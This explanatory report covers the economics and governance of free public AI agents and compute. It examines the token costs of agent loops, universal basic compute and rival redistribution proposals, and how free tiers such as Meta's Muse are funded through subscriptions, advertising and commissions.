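# Free public access to AI agents and compute: who gains, who bears the risk, and how it is governed

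## What a free AI agent is and why its cost matters

Free public access to AI agents means that a company or government lets people use, without charge, software that carries out tasks for them. The two main examples are from late 2026. On 8 September Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched Muse, a personal agent for adults in the United States that can send email, fill in forms and book travel. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes it as "free for most of what people need", with subscriptions for people who want more. In South Korea, three groups of companies led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao are due to open agents and chatbots to the public on 15 December under a state programme, AI for All, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026). Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up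 competition with Pickle* that these will be free to all citizens, with no usage limits.

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, such as a browser, files, accounts or a means of payment, that let it carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A chatbot can help draft an email, while an agent can in principle read a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it, an example from ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Compute is the processing power, mostly on specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. Running a trained model is called inference. Models read and write text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of a longer one, and providers meter and price use by the token.

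A free tier is the version of a paid service that a provider offers at no charge, usually with a weaker model or lower limits. A quota limits how much a user can consume in a given period. An open-weight model is one that anyone can run on their own hardware, because its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are available to download.

### One errand, step by step

Suppose a traveller wants to move a Friday flight to Saturday and pay no more than $100 for the change. A chatbot reads the request and writes advice on changing a booking in one pass, but the traveller still has to make the change.

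An agent works in a loop. It reads the request, its standing instructions, any stored notes about the traveller and the booking itself. It then plans to look up the fare rules, search for Saturday seats and compare prices. It acts by calling a tool, such as opening the airline's website and entering the booking code, and checks the result. If the fare does not allow online changes or the form rejects the date, the agent revises the plan and tries again. *AgentDecarbonizer* (Yan, Li and Liu, 2026) describes this sequence in general terms: an agent plans actions, uses tools, validates intermediate results and retries failed steps before it delivers an outcome. Muse also pauses for its user's approval before a purchase.

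Each turn of the loop takes at least one new run of the model, and the model retains nothing between runs. The agent software therefore resends the whole record each time, including pages the model has already processed and actions that failed. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that pass the full history unchanged into every later round. Personal agents add further input. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent for general tasks, reloads configuration files and memory data as well as the conversation, and *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) identifies this reloading as a reason token use builds up even on seemingly simple jobs.

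Some arithmetic shows how fast. If the first model call carries *c* tokens and each later call adds *d* tokens of new material, then over *n* calls the model reads

*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total. Take a modest errand with 3,000 tokens at the start, 500 new tokens per step and 20 steps. The record is only 12,500 tokens long at the last step, but the model has by then read 155,000. Doubling the errand to 40 steps brings the total to 510,000, more than three times as much. The average call in the 20-step example carries 7,750 tokens, which is realistic: in *DecisionBench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-step work, four models averaged between roughly 4,700 and 9,600 tokens per call.

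Providers offset part of this growth with caching, which stores the processing already done on a stretch of text so that the next call can reuse it at a steep discount. In the 60 OpenClaw tasks that Yan and colleagues analysed, input made up 99.1% of all tokens, and caching avoided recomputing 94.6% of that input. But when Bai and colleagues broke down the bills for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, these discounted re-readings were so numerous that they were still the largest cost in every phase of the work.

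### How much more than a chat

Published estimates of how many more tokens an agent uses than a chat differ by a factor of several hundred. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in 2025 that its agents typically use about four times the tokens of a chat and that systems of several agents use about 15 times, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Bai and colleagues found that agents fixing real software faults used about 1,200 times the tokens of a multi-round conversation about code. Anthropic averaged over its own mix of agent use, while Bai and colleagues measured coding agents, which have to read large parts of an unfamiliar program.

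The errands that free agents advertise also vary widely in how many tokens they use. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) tested a lean browser agent that needed about 35,000 tokens per task. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, including purchases, appointments and travel, and blocked only the final submission so that no real order went through. The eight models tested averaged between 1.18 million and 5.81 million tokens per task, at a price of $0.11 to $7.51.

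The standard test for flight changes is the airline part of TAU-bench, in which a second language model plays the customer and the agent must follow a detailed policy document using a limited set of functions (*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, 2026). *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) put the average cost at $0.44 per task, with a range from $0.01 to $3.61. *DecisionBench*, which used newer models and mixed airline with retail tasks, put it at $0.15. So rebooking a flight through a limited set of functions costs cents, while a comparable job on live web pages can cost dollars. The interface doesn't explain the whole gap, because the tests also use different models and agent software, but long pages and detailed forms do give an agent much more to read.

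Longer projects cost far more. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests agents on tasks they carry out through a computer's command line. These tasks took an average of 262 model calls and 94 minutes, and cost an estimated $48 each.

A provider also cannot know in advance what a task will cost. Bai and colleagues found that runs of the same coding task differed by up to 30 times. The more expensive runs were not reliably more accurate, and many repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Models' forecasts of their own token use correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use (0.39 at best) and were systematically too low. The researchers argue that a flat subscription works for a chatbot because a typical user consumes a predictable and bounded amount. That assumption does not hold for agents, so a provider that offers them for free faces the same problem.

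### Why somebody has to pay

Once ordinary software such as a word processor exists, supplying it to another user costs almost nothing. Each agent task adds to the provider's costs because it occupies chips and draws power while it runs.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the energy used by a downloadable model, Qwen3.8-27B, as it worked through 50 coding tasks, one at a time, on a server with two Nvidia chips. The server drew 1,406 watts on average and used about 2,989 kilojoules (0.83 kilowatt-hours) per task, which implies roughly 35 minutes of server time for each. Yan and colleagues cite company figures of 0.24 watt-hours for a median Gemini query and 0.34 for an average ChatGPT query. By those figures, a coding task used a few thousand times as much energy as a chatbot query.

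That ratio overstates the gap for a commercial service. Large providers process many requests on the same chips at once, and when Luo and colleagues did this with ordinary chat prompts, the energy per token fell by a factor of 3.2 as traffic rose from one request per second to 16. But between eight and 16 requests per second, the server's output rose only from 1,449 to 1,494 tokens per second because it had reached capacity. Beyond that point, a further task has to wait or run on another server.

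At *DecisionBench*'s 15 cents per errand, a person who delegates one errand a day uses about $55 of inference a year, and a million such people use $55 million. At the highest *ClawBench* average, that person uses over $2,700 a year. These are list prices, which may exceed what the work costs a large provider. Cheaper models may also cut the cost of the simplest errands to almost nothing, but people are likely to give cheap agents more to do.

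"Free" therefore means that someone other than the user pays, that the provider limits use, or often both. AI for All has no usage limits, but the state helps pay for it. *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026) reports that the state is supplying the three operators with 512 Nvidia B200 chips this year and will later support the cost of running the service. If demand exceeds what the chips can handle, the service will have to run more slowly, use lighter models or get more money.

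### Four kinds of free access

Public debate uses the same word for four arrangements with different payers and different limits.

| Kind | What the person gets | Who pays | What limits use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tier | The basic version of a paid service, with no end date | The provider, out of other income | A quota, a weaker model, or both |
| Promotional giveaway | A paid plan for a few months, or a fixed credit | The provider, as a marketing expense | The end date or the size of the credit |
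| Public service | An agent that the state funds for everyone eligible | Taxpayers, sometimes together with the operators | The budget and the supply of chips |
| Model to download | The parameters of an open-weight model | The developer for training, the user for hardware and power | The user's own hardware |

Muse is a free tier, and AI for All is a public service. A temporary giveaway may include the provider's best model, which can make it look more generous than either. But by the time the provider starts charging, the user may have connected accounts to the agent and built routines around it.

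Downloading a model removes the quota, but the user then pays for inference. The server in the energy study had two chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each, much more than a household computer has, although smaller models need less. The agent software OpenClaw is free to install, but it needs a model to work. Yan and colleagues ran it on a small desktop computer that sent every model call to GPT-5.4, for which OpenAI charges by the token.

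### Access, quality and number

Agentic inequality refers to differences in power and opportunity that come from unequal access to AI agents, including differences in the quality and number of agents people can use. A free offer most directly affects whether a person has an agent at all, but it may not reach everyone. Muse, for example, was at first available only to adults in one country.

Quality is harder to equalise because better results often cost more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran the 50 airline tasks with 14 models inside the same agent software. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54% of them for $180.49, and DeepSeek V3 completed 18% for $10.73. Higher spending didn't always improve results, since DeepSeek R1 cost $30.18 and completed 10%. Even so, a provider has an incentive to keep a free tier cheap by using a light model, which leaves users with more failed tasks. In *ClawBench*,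 the cheapest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, cost 11 cents per attempt and finished about one task in 30. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the eight models, cost $7.51 per attempt and finished a third. Newer models have since replaced both, so these success rates are dated, but the trade-off between price and quality persists. On the long command-line tasks, GPT-6 Astra had both the highest pass rate and by far the highest cost.

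The number of agents a person can run also matters. In Anthropic's internal research test, a lead agent with several subordinate agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the group divided the search and succeeded, while the single agent worked through it slowly and failed. *Networking-Aware Energy Efficiency in Agentic AI Inference* (2026) points out that agents on the same job can repeat one another's work, so the gains do not grow in proportion to the number of agents. Still, someone who can pay for 15 times the tokens can attempt jobs that a person with one rationed agent cannot. Agent capacity measures how many agents a person can command, of what quality and for how long.

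### Who gains and who bears the cost

Users can save time and get help with tasks they would otherwise do badly or not at all. In exchange, they give an agent access to their accounts, data and sometimes money. Providers pay for inference and hope to win paying customers or become a lasting part of people's daily routines. Where the state funds the service, taxpayers pay part of the inference cost whether or not they use it.

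Some people have to deal with agents without having chosen to. Pickle, a Korean-language rival to Muse, gained more than 400,000 monthly users in just over 40 days, and one of its attractions is that it calls companies' customer service centres for them. The employee who answers spends working time on a call that took the user no effort to make. Nam reports that some Korean services have already restricted agents over concerns about accountability, identity verification and personal data. People can also use free capacity for fraud or intrusion, and their victims may never have used an agent.

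## Proposals to give everyone a share of AI compute

Some proposals would entitle every person to a share of AI compute. The best known is universal basic compute, in which each person receives an amount of compute to use, sell or give away. The name plays on universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone. A share that the holder can sell is closer to property than a free tier, whose terms the provider can change. Designers of such a share therefore have to settle who issues it, what it entitles the holder to, and why it would do more good than cash of the same value.

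### From a slice of GPT-7 to a compute budget

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, suggested universal basic compute on a podcast in May 2024. Everyone would get a share of the compute of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. TechSpot reports that Altman had earlier run a trial that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. He still thought cash might solve some problems, but Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes him wondering whether AI had opened up better options. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* reports his reason, which is that anyone with a share would "own like part of the productivity". He didn't go into further detail.

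That leaves unclear whether a slice of compute is an allowance or an asset. An allowance might be ten million tokens a month, which works like a voucher. An asset might be a hundred-millionth of the chips that run the model, with a claim on what those chips earn. Altman's remark about productivity only makes sense for an asset, because someone with a fixed allowance gains nothing when the owner of the chips earns more from other customers.

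Altman returned to the idea in February 2025 in *Three Observations*, an essay on the economics of AI. He worried that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", and wrote that OpenAI was open to "strange-sounding ideas" such as a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. The essay doesn't specify an amount, a payer or a right to resell. As an alternative, Altman suggested driving the cost of AI down so far that people wouldn't need a budget. Cheap AI would help anyone who has a use for it, but it would do less for the balance between capital and labour, since the same people would still own the chips and models.

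### OpenAI's 2026 papers

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper on how governments should prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the smartest humans. The company argues for a "right to AI" that includes access for schools, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper*. The Decoder reports that the paper treats access to AI as a condition of taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity.

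However, the right does not guarantee access to the strongest models. In a passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI writes that people should be able to take part in the AI economy without them. It says people need AI that is useful and affordable, protects privacy and gives them more control over their lives. In Semafor's earlier *To get AI right, it should be a right*, OpenAI called for free, useful tools for everyone but not unmediated access to the most advanced systems. A person could therefore have this right in full and still command fewer and weaker agents than a paying customer. They would also have nothing to sell, because the right is to a service.

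The paper addresses ownership separately, proposing a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. The fund could buy long-term assets in AI companies and other firms that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI leaves it to policymakers and AI companies to work out how to fund it initially. It also wants to shift taxes from wages towards corporate income and capital gains, but it doesn't propose a corporate tax rate, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*.

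OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that accompanies the paper, describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI also offers researchers who develop them grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The credits are themselves a small compute grant, which recipients can spend only with OpenAI.

Critics doubt OpenAI's motives. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Lichtenberg quotes, called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* compares the paper with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety audits of advanced models and set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. OpenAI lobbied the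 governor to veto the bill, and he did, though the article allows that OpenAI may have objected mainly to a single state regulating such models.

OpenAI's later documents also favour access over a tradable share. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, set the goal of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work), to use as much as they need. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), addressed to G20 ministers, recommends making agents available to everyone through schools, libraries and employment services, while reserving compute credits for people starting businesses. OpenAI's public policy agenda of June 2026 supports affordable access but only "contemplates" public wealth funds.

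In 2026 Altman said that he no longer believed in universal basic income as much as he once had, because a fixed payment would not provide what people are going to need. He now prefers "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as Weeks reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, so compute remains one option among several.

### The rivals: income, equity and public funds

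*Controlling the capital after AGI*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI, sorts proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control each gives people over capital, the assets that produce income (Trammell and Ho, 2026). Charity gives them none. Universal basic income gives them very little, since citizens can only vote for politicians who tax and regulate the firms. A sovereign wealth fund gives somewhat more, because the state owns shares and can vote them and collect dividends even if a firm moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves, perhaps with limits on selling them. The most extreme option adds a "kill switch", which would let each owner direct or shut down a piece of valuable equipment. Universal basic services, which supply particular goods such as free housing or food, are a separate option.

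Trammell and Ho do not include compute grants in their list, and they use UBC to mean universal basic capital. Which category a compute grant would fall into depends on its design. A monthly token allowance from the state would be a basic service, while ownership of a fraction of the chips would be basic capital. If a company handed out tokens voluntarily, the grant would count as philanthropy, and Trammell and Ho say they know of nobody who proposes relying on that.

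| Proposal | What each person receives | From whom | Can the person sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic compute (Altman, 2024) | A slice of a model's compute | Not specified; the example was an OpenAI model | Yes, or donate it |
| Compute budget (Altman, 2025) | Enough compute to use a lot of AI | Not specified | Not specified |
| Right to AI (OpenAI, 2026) | Use of free or affordable AI tools | Providers and public institutions | No |
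| Universal basic income | Cash | The state | It is already money |
| Universal basic capital | Shares or other assets | The state | Yes, perhaps with limits |
| Public or sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or public services | A fund that the state owns | Usually not the stake itself |

In 2026, politicians focused on equity in AI companies. President Trump planned to meet the companies about giving Americans a stake in them, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half, but no legal mechanism existed for either, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes talks about a donation of 1% to 5% of OpenAI, with no taxpayer money involved. By July, Altman was suggesting that every leading AI company should give 5% to US sovereign funds, according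 to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. In October, Anthropic announced its own fund, seeded with 5% of its shares if stockholders approve, according to Diamandis (2026), in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*.

These stakes are large for a company but would give each citizen little. At the $850 billion valuation in Stan's article, 5% of OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each person would receive $5 annually. Giving everyone $100 of compute a year would cost $34 billion annually, so the whole donation would last 15 months. Diamandis similarly says that Anthropic's fund and Elon Musk's gift of SpaceX shares to American children together equal about two days of the country's paychecks.

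A recurring levy would build up faster. Gardels cites another proposal by Altman, a yearly tax on highly valued companies of 2.5% of their market value, paid in shares. If a company issued new shares to pay the tax and the fund never sold any, the fund would own a fraction 1 − 0.975ⁿ of the company after *n* years, which is 22% after ten years and 40% after twenty. Existing shareholders would bear the cost through dilution, which makes this a much bigger political demand than a one-off gift.

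Bostrom (2025) proposes a market approach, in which AI companies encourage wide international shareholding under stronger corporate governance and government rules. People in many countries could buy a stake, but those without savings would need someone to give them one.

A state that gave out compute would also have to pay for it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) examine taxes, including taxes on compute and tokens, for an economy in which AI displaces labour. They find that consumption taxes may become the main source of revenue at first, and that taxing autonomous AI systems may become necessary once those systems absorb a growing share of resources. Funding a compute grant with a token tax could raise the price of any AI use beyond the grant.

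### Compute or cash

An in-kind transfer is a benefit given as a good or service instead of money. Economists usually prefer cash because a person with $100 can buy $100 of compute or something more useful to them. Compute is therefore worth at most as much to the recipient as the cash it cost, provided that the recipient could buy it at the same price as the provider.

How much less a compute grant is worth than cash depends on what the person would have bought anyway. For someone who already spends $240 a year on AI, a $100 grant is as good as cash because it frees up $100 of their own money. Someone who would have bought no compute saves nothing, and can only use the grant or let it lapse.

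Trammell and Ho give three general reasons to provide something in kind instead of cash: people may make poor choices with cash, their choices may affect others, and the state may be able to supply the thing more cheaply in bulk. They are writing about capital, but the reasoning also applies to compute. The case for granting compute rests mainly on shortage, effects on others and the fear of being priced out.

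Giving people money to buy AI works less well when compute is scarce, because money doesn't create chips. Suppose data centres can supply at most one million hours of agent work this month. If the state gives people money for AI, they bid against existing customers, the price rises, and part of the money ends up with the owners of the chips. If the state instead reserves 100,000 hours for the public, it can guarantee that people get them, but other buyers lose 100,000 hours that they may have valued more. Neither policy relieves the shortage, which would take more chips or more efficient models. In *The Participation Economy*, OpenAI warns that if inference is scarce or expensive, society will ration it and leave valuable work undone.

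The spillover argument is that other people gain when someone uses AI, for instance because that person learns a skill or starts a business that hires. A recipient who considers only their own benefit will use too little AI. Tying the grant to compute is worthwhile if the user's benefit plus the benefit to others exceeds the cost. But some uses harm other people, and subtracting that harm can leave a total benefit smaller than the cost.

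People may also fear that they will be priced out later. If prices rise, a fixed cash payment buys less agent work, while a claim on a fixed amount of work still provides that amount. This fear looks misplaced for any given level of ability, because Altman estimates in *Three Observations* that its cost falls about tenfold each year. But the strongest agents do longer jobs and can cost far more per task, so people may be able to afford last year's abilities and still be outbid for this year's. An allowance only helps with that if it covers the newest models, which OpenAI's right to AI does not promise. A cash payment that rises with the price of compute would give similar protection and leave people free to spend it on something else.

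### Two people and a $100 grant

Suppose Ana and Ben each receive compute with a market price of $100. Ana runs a small business and has a backlog of work for agents, so the grant is worth the full $100 to her. The writer James O'Malley describes a similar shortage in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* (2026), saying he ran out of tokens so often that he thought of asking for more as a Christmas present. Ben uses AI now and then for letters and travel plans, and would pay at most $20 for the grant.

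If resale is legal and costs nothing, Ben can sell his share for $100 to a company that needs it. Ana then has $100 of compute and Ben has $100 in cash. They would have ended up with the same things if the state had given each of them $100 in cash and Ana had spent hers on compute. The state would then not have needed to set up an entitlement, a marketplace and a system of accounts.

Ben may get less than $100 if many people sell their compute at once. At a price of $60, he is still $40 better off than if he used the compute himself, but $40 of the public's grant goes to the buyer as a discount.

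If resale is illegal, Ben uses the compute for things that are worth $20 to him, and $200 of compute produces $120 of benefit.

| Arrangement | Ana's benefit | Ben's benefit | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 in cash each | $100 | $100 | None | $200 |
| Compute, resale at $100 | $100 | $100 | None | $200 |
| Compute, resale at $60 | $100 | $60 | $40 | $200 |
| Compute, no resale | $100 | $20 | None | $120 |

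The $80 loss is an upper estimate. If Ben leaves most of his allowance unused, the provider can sell that capacity to someone else. This is one reason a quota that nobody can resell suits a provider, because it can advertise a generous allowance and pay only for the part people use. The loss is also smaller if the compute costs the provider only $30 to supply, since Ben's $20 of benefit nearly covers that. Ben's use could also benefit other people, but those benefits would have to be worth $80 before a $100 grant broke even at market prices.

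Allowing resale avoids the loss, but the compute is then less widely spread. If ten million people received the grant and three quarters of them were like Ben, they would put $750 million of the $1 billion of compute up for sale. The highest bidders would probably be heavy business users. In OpenAI's figures for June 2026, firms in the top tenth by AI use produced 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as a typical firm, up from 2.6 times in January. Millions of people would have a little more money, but agent capacity would be about as concentrated as before.

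The design of the grant therefore depends on its purpose. If the aim is to raise incomes, resale does no harm, but giving cash would be simpler. To let ordinary people command more agents, a designer has to restrict resale and accept that some recipients will get little from the grant. Training might increase the amount Ben would pay above $20. OpenAI attributes the gap between firms partly to tools, training and how they organise work, and the same may hold for individuals.

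One compromise is for the issuer to buy back Ben's unused share for $60, which leaves him $40 better off and costs less than supplying $100 of compute at market price. Another is to allow donations but no sales, although Ben could disguise a sale as a donation by taking payment privately. He could get around even a strict ban by running jobs for other people and charging them. The rules also need to cover future allowances, because if Ben could sell the next ten years of his share for a lump sum, he might end up with neither compute nor money. Trammell and Ho note that a state might restrict borrowing against a future basic income for the same reason, as US law already does for social security.

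### Compute that loses its value

If the cost of a given level of AI falls tenfold each year, $100 worth of tokens for today's model will be worth $10 in a year and $1 in two. That is a loss of about 17% a month, which makes tokens a very poor way to save. Altman's rate is an estimate from a company that sells AI, but even with a much slower decline, a stock of tokens could not support someone for life.

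The usual reply is to define the grant differently. A credit in dollars keeps its face value and buys more work as prices fall. A fixed fraction of a provider's total capacity grows as the provider adds chips, as long as somebody pays for the new ones. Owning particular chips is riskier because they wear out, newer ones outperform them, and the holder would need to save for replacements. A shareholder doesn't need to do this, since a company can reinvest part of its income in new equipment. This is a strong argument for equity over compute for anyone who wants a lasting claim on what AI produces.

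Falling prices also weaken the case for the grant. If basic agent work soon costs almost nothing, a free tier may supply as much of it as most people want. The grant would then matter mainly for expensive work, such as long projects or large teams of agents, and $100 would not buy much of that.

### Dependence on the issuer

A person who relies on one company's compute has to accept that company's models, prices and rules. The company can replace the model with a weaker one, raise the number of tokens a task takes or close the account. Weeks argues that such schemes risk replacing democratic citizenship with dependence on corporations, and that real redistribution requires legislation and progressive taxes. People can't vote on a company's terms of service the way they can vote out a government that cuts their benefits.

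A public voucher that any qualified provider must accept would let recipients leave a provider that treated them badly, particularly if they could take their data and their agents' settings with them. OpenAI itself recommends this kind of portability in *The Participation Economy*. The voucher would work less well in a market with few sellers. *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026), a response to the Meta chief executive's call to distribute superintelligence widely, notes that a handful of technology giants reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. Smaller providers often rent their chips from those giants, so switching providers may not change who owns the machines. Open-weight models don't remove the problem. Goodman cites a 2024 US government report that identified access to compute as a significant chokepoint for innovation with them.

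Public issuers can also be unreliable. Some people worry that a state would have little reason to keep paying citizens whose labour it no longer needed, and this is the main argument for giving them capital they control. Trammell and Ho think the worry may be too fatalistic, since every developed country already supports large groups who do little paid work, especially the elderly. Compute offers weak protection against this risk because the chips sit in someone else's data centre, and whoever runs it can switch off the holder's share.

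### A company that issues something like money

If everyone receives tokens each month and can transfer them, people may start to pay one another in tokens. The issuer would then hold powers that normally belong to a central bank. It could issue more tokens than it has the compute to redeem, change how much work a token buys, or freeze an account. Compute cannot be stored, so an hour when a chip sits idle is lost. If people saved their tokens and all spent them in the same week, the issuer would have to make them wait or cut the value of each token, much like a bank facing a run.

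Tokens would make a bad currency even with an honest issuer. If their price fell at Altman's rate, a meal that costs one million tokens this year would cost ten million next year. Private tokens can also collapse for other reasons. The token of World, a cryptocurrency project that Altman supports, fell from $11.82 in March 2024 to about 25 cents, according to Coinlive. World's token is not a claim on compute, so its fall is weak evidence of how a compute token would trade, but it shows that people who keep savings in a privately issued token can lose most of them.

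An issuer can avoid most of this by making the allowance expire each month and banning transfers, as mobile phone companies often do with data. Airline miles and gift cards suggest that companies can run limited private credits without threatening the monetary system. But these rules remove the rights to sell and give away compute that set Altman's original proposal apart, and universal basic compute becomes a quota on a free service. The OpenAI Foundation programme described in Siddarth and Zaremba's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* may fund work on such choices. It has an initial $250 million and lists access to compute, along with income, capital and public services, as a way to share the gains from AI. Siddarth and Zaremba intend to find out how each approach would be financed, who would run it and what risks it would create. Nobody has yet published those answers for compute.

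## Who pays for free agents and how access is rationed

Most people who use an agent for free get a quota that a company sets and pays for. The company has to recover the cost from subscribers, advertisers, merchants or investors. Whether it can depends mainly on how much work free users give their agents, because a few very active users can cost more than all the others combined.

### What one free user costs

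A free user's monthly cost is the number of tasks, times the tokens per task, times the cost per token:

*C* = *n* × *t* × *p*

Against this, the company can count an income of

*R* = *a* + *m* + *d* + *s*(*P* − *K*)

Here *a* is advertising income per free user, *m* is commission from merchants and *d* is the value of the user's data. The last term covers upgrades, where *s* is the number of subscribers per free user, *P* is the subscription price and *K* is the cost of serving a subscriber. If *R* is smaller than *C*, the free tier loses money. A company may accept this loss for some years to win market share.

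Meta's prices allow a rough estimate of *p*. For Muse Spark 1.3, which belongs to the model family behind Muse, Meta charges outside developers $1.25 per million new input tokens, $0.15 per million cached input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. The cached price matters most because agents mostly reread old text. At these prices, a million tokens in the mix that Yan and colleagues found in OpenClaw cost 24.6 cents.

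Suppose a light user delegates ten errands a month at 1.2 million tokens each, about the lowest average in *ClawBench*, and a heavy user uses the free tier's full allowance. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set that allowance at 100 million tokens a week in a launch post quoted in *Meta Muse pricing* (Samiadjie, 2026). That is 433 million tokens a month, enough for about 12 such errands a day. Few people have that many errands, but an agent that writes software or watches prices around the clock could use that many tokens.

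| | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per month | 12 million | 433 million |
| Monthly cost at Meta's standard price | $2.95 | $106 |
| Monthly cost at Meta's price for customers who share data | $0.11 | $3.91 |

Free provision fails because of heavy users. If three free users in 100 used their full allowance and the rest were light users, the three would cost more at the standard price than the other 97 combined.

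The last row uses the much lower price that Meta charges customers who let it use their data to improve its products: $0.10, $0.002 and $0.20 per million tokens. If that price covers Meta's running costs, even the heavy user is affordable. But Meta may be selling below cost to obtain the data, so the true figure could lie between the two rows or outside them. The estimate also assumes that Muse counts every reread token towards the allowance.

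Early signs suggest that most people are light users. A Gizmodo writer who tried to use a lot of tokens, by having Muse build games and a browser-based imitation of a Mac, used only about 11% of the weekly allowance. About a quarter of the people who set up a Muse agent use it daily, according to *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on Meta's October earnings call.

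Ten million light users would cost $354 million a year at the standard price, and a billion would cost $35 billion. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was building capacity for more than a billion people over the next few years and expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient. A tenfold improvement would cut the annual cost of a billion light users to $3.5 billion.

That only works if *t* doesn't grow in the meantime. *Meta Muse Spark 1.2 pricing* (Kharisma, 2026) notes that Meta left its token prices unchanged when it moved from Muse Spark 1.1 to 1.2, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the average cost of a benchmark task rose from $0.29 to $0.40. Agent software also adds tokens that the user never sees. *Meta Muse Code pricing* (Nugraha, 2026) quotes a developer who typed "hi" into Muse Code, Meta's coding agent, and saw it use 20,400 tokens.

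### Subscriptions

Muse has two paid plans, Power at $20 a month and Max at $100. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects the vast majority of people to manage within the free tier and says subscriptions from "real power users" help cover compute costs.

Meta would need about 15 Power subscribers for every 100 light users to cover the free tier at its standard price for inference, even if those subscribers cost nothing to serve. Power reportedly includes 500 million tokens a week and Max three billion, though Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed these limits. A subscriber who used the full quota would consume about $530 of tokens a month on Power and $3,200 on Max. Meta is therefore either paying much less than its standard price or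 counting on subscribers to leave most of their quota unused, and probably both.

Other companies face the same problem with flat prices. Anthropic estimates that its coding agent, Claude Code, costs $150 to $250 per developer per month, according to Nugraha, but the cheapest plan that includes it costs $20. When a heavy user upgrades, the provider loses less but may still lose money.

### Advertising

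ChatGPT offers the clearest test of whether advertising can pay for free AI. In August 2026, less than 200 days after introducing ads, OpenAI announced that ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) credits the ad-supported free tier with helping to keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion weekly users. By early December, the annual rate had reached $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That figure followed Cyber Monday, a peak day for online shopping, but the rate was $2 billion before the holiday period. OpenAI projects total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026.

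$3 billion a year spread over a billion users is 25 cents per person per month. Income per person who sees ads must be higher, because the billion includes subscribers to plans without ads and people in countries where OpenAI has only recently begun to sell them. Still, 25 cents buys about a million tokens at Meta's standard price, not quite enough for one errand. Advertising can cover much of the cost of short chats, but at this level it can't pay for an agent that someone uses every day.

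An agent also offers fewer chances to show ads. A person who compares hotels in a chatbot reads several screens of text, any of which could carry an ad. If an agent books the hotel while the person is asleep, it uses far more compute and may show only a confirmation. Advertisers would have to pay more for each ad or pay to influence the agent's choice, and paying for influence could bias the agent against its user.

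Advertiser demand is also uncertain. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that days before the August announcement, advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results from ChatGPT ads.

### Commissions, data and market share

Muse carries no advertising, and Meta plans to earn money from purchases instead. Zuckerberg said in October that Meta would charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Сизов reports that more than a quarter of engaged users who shopped through the agent spent over $200 per purchase on average.

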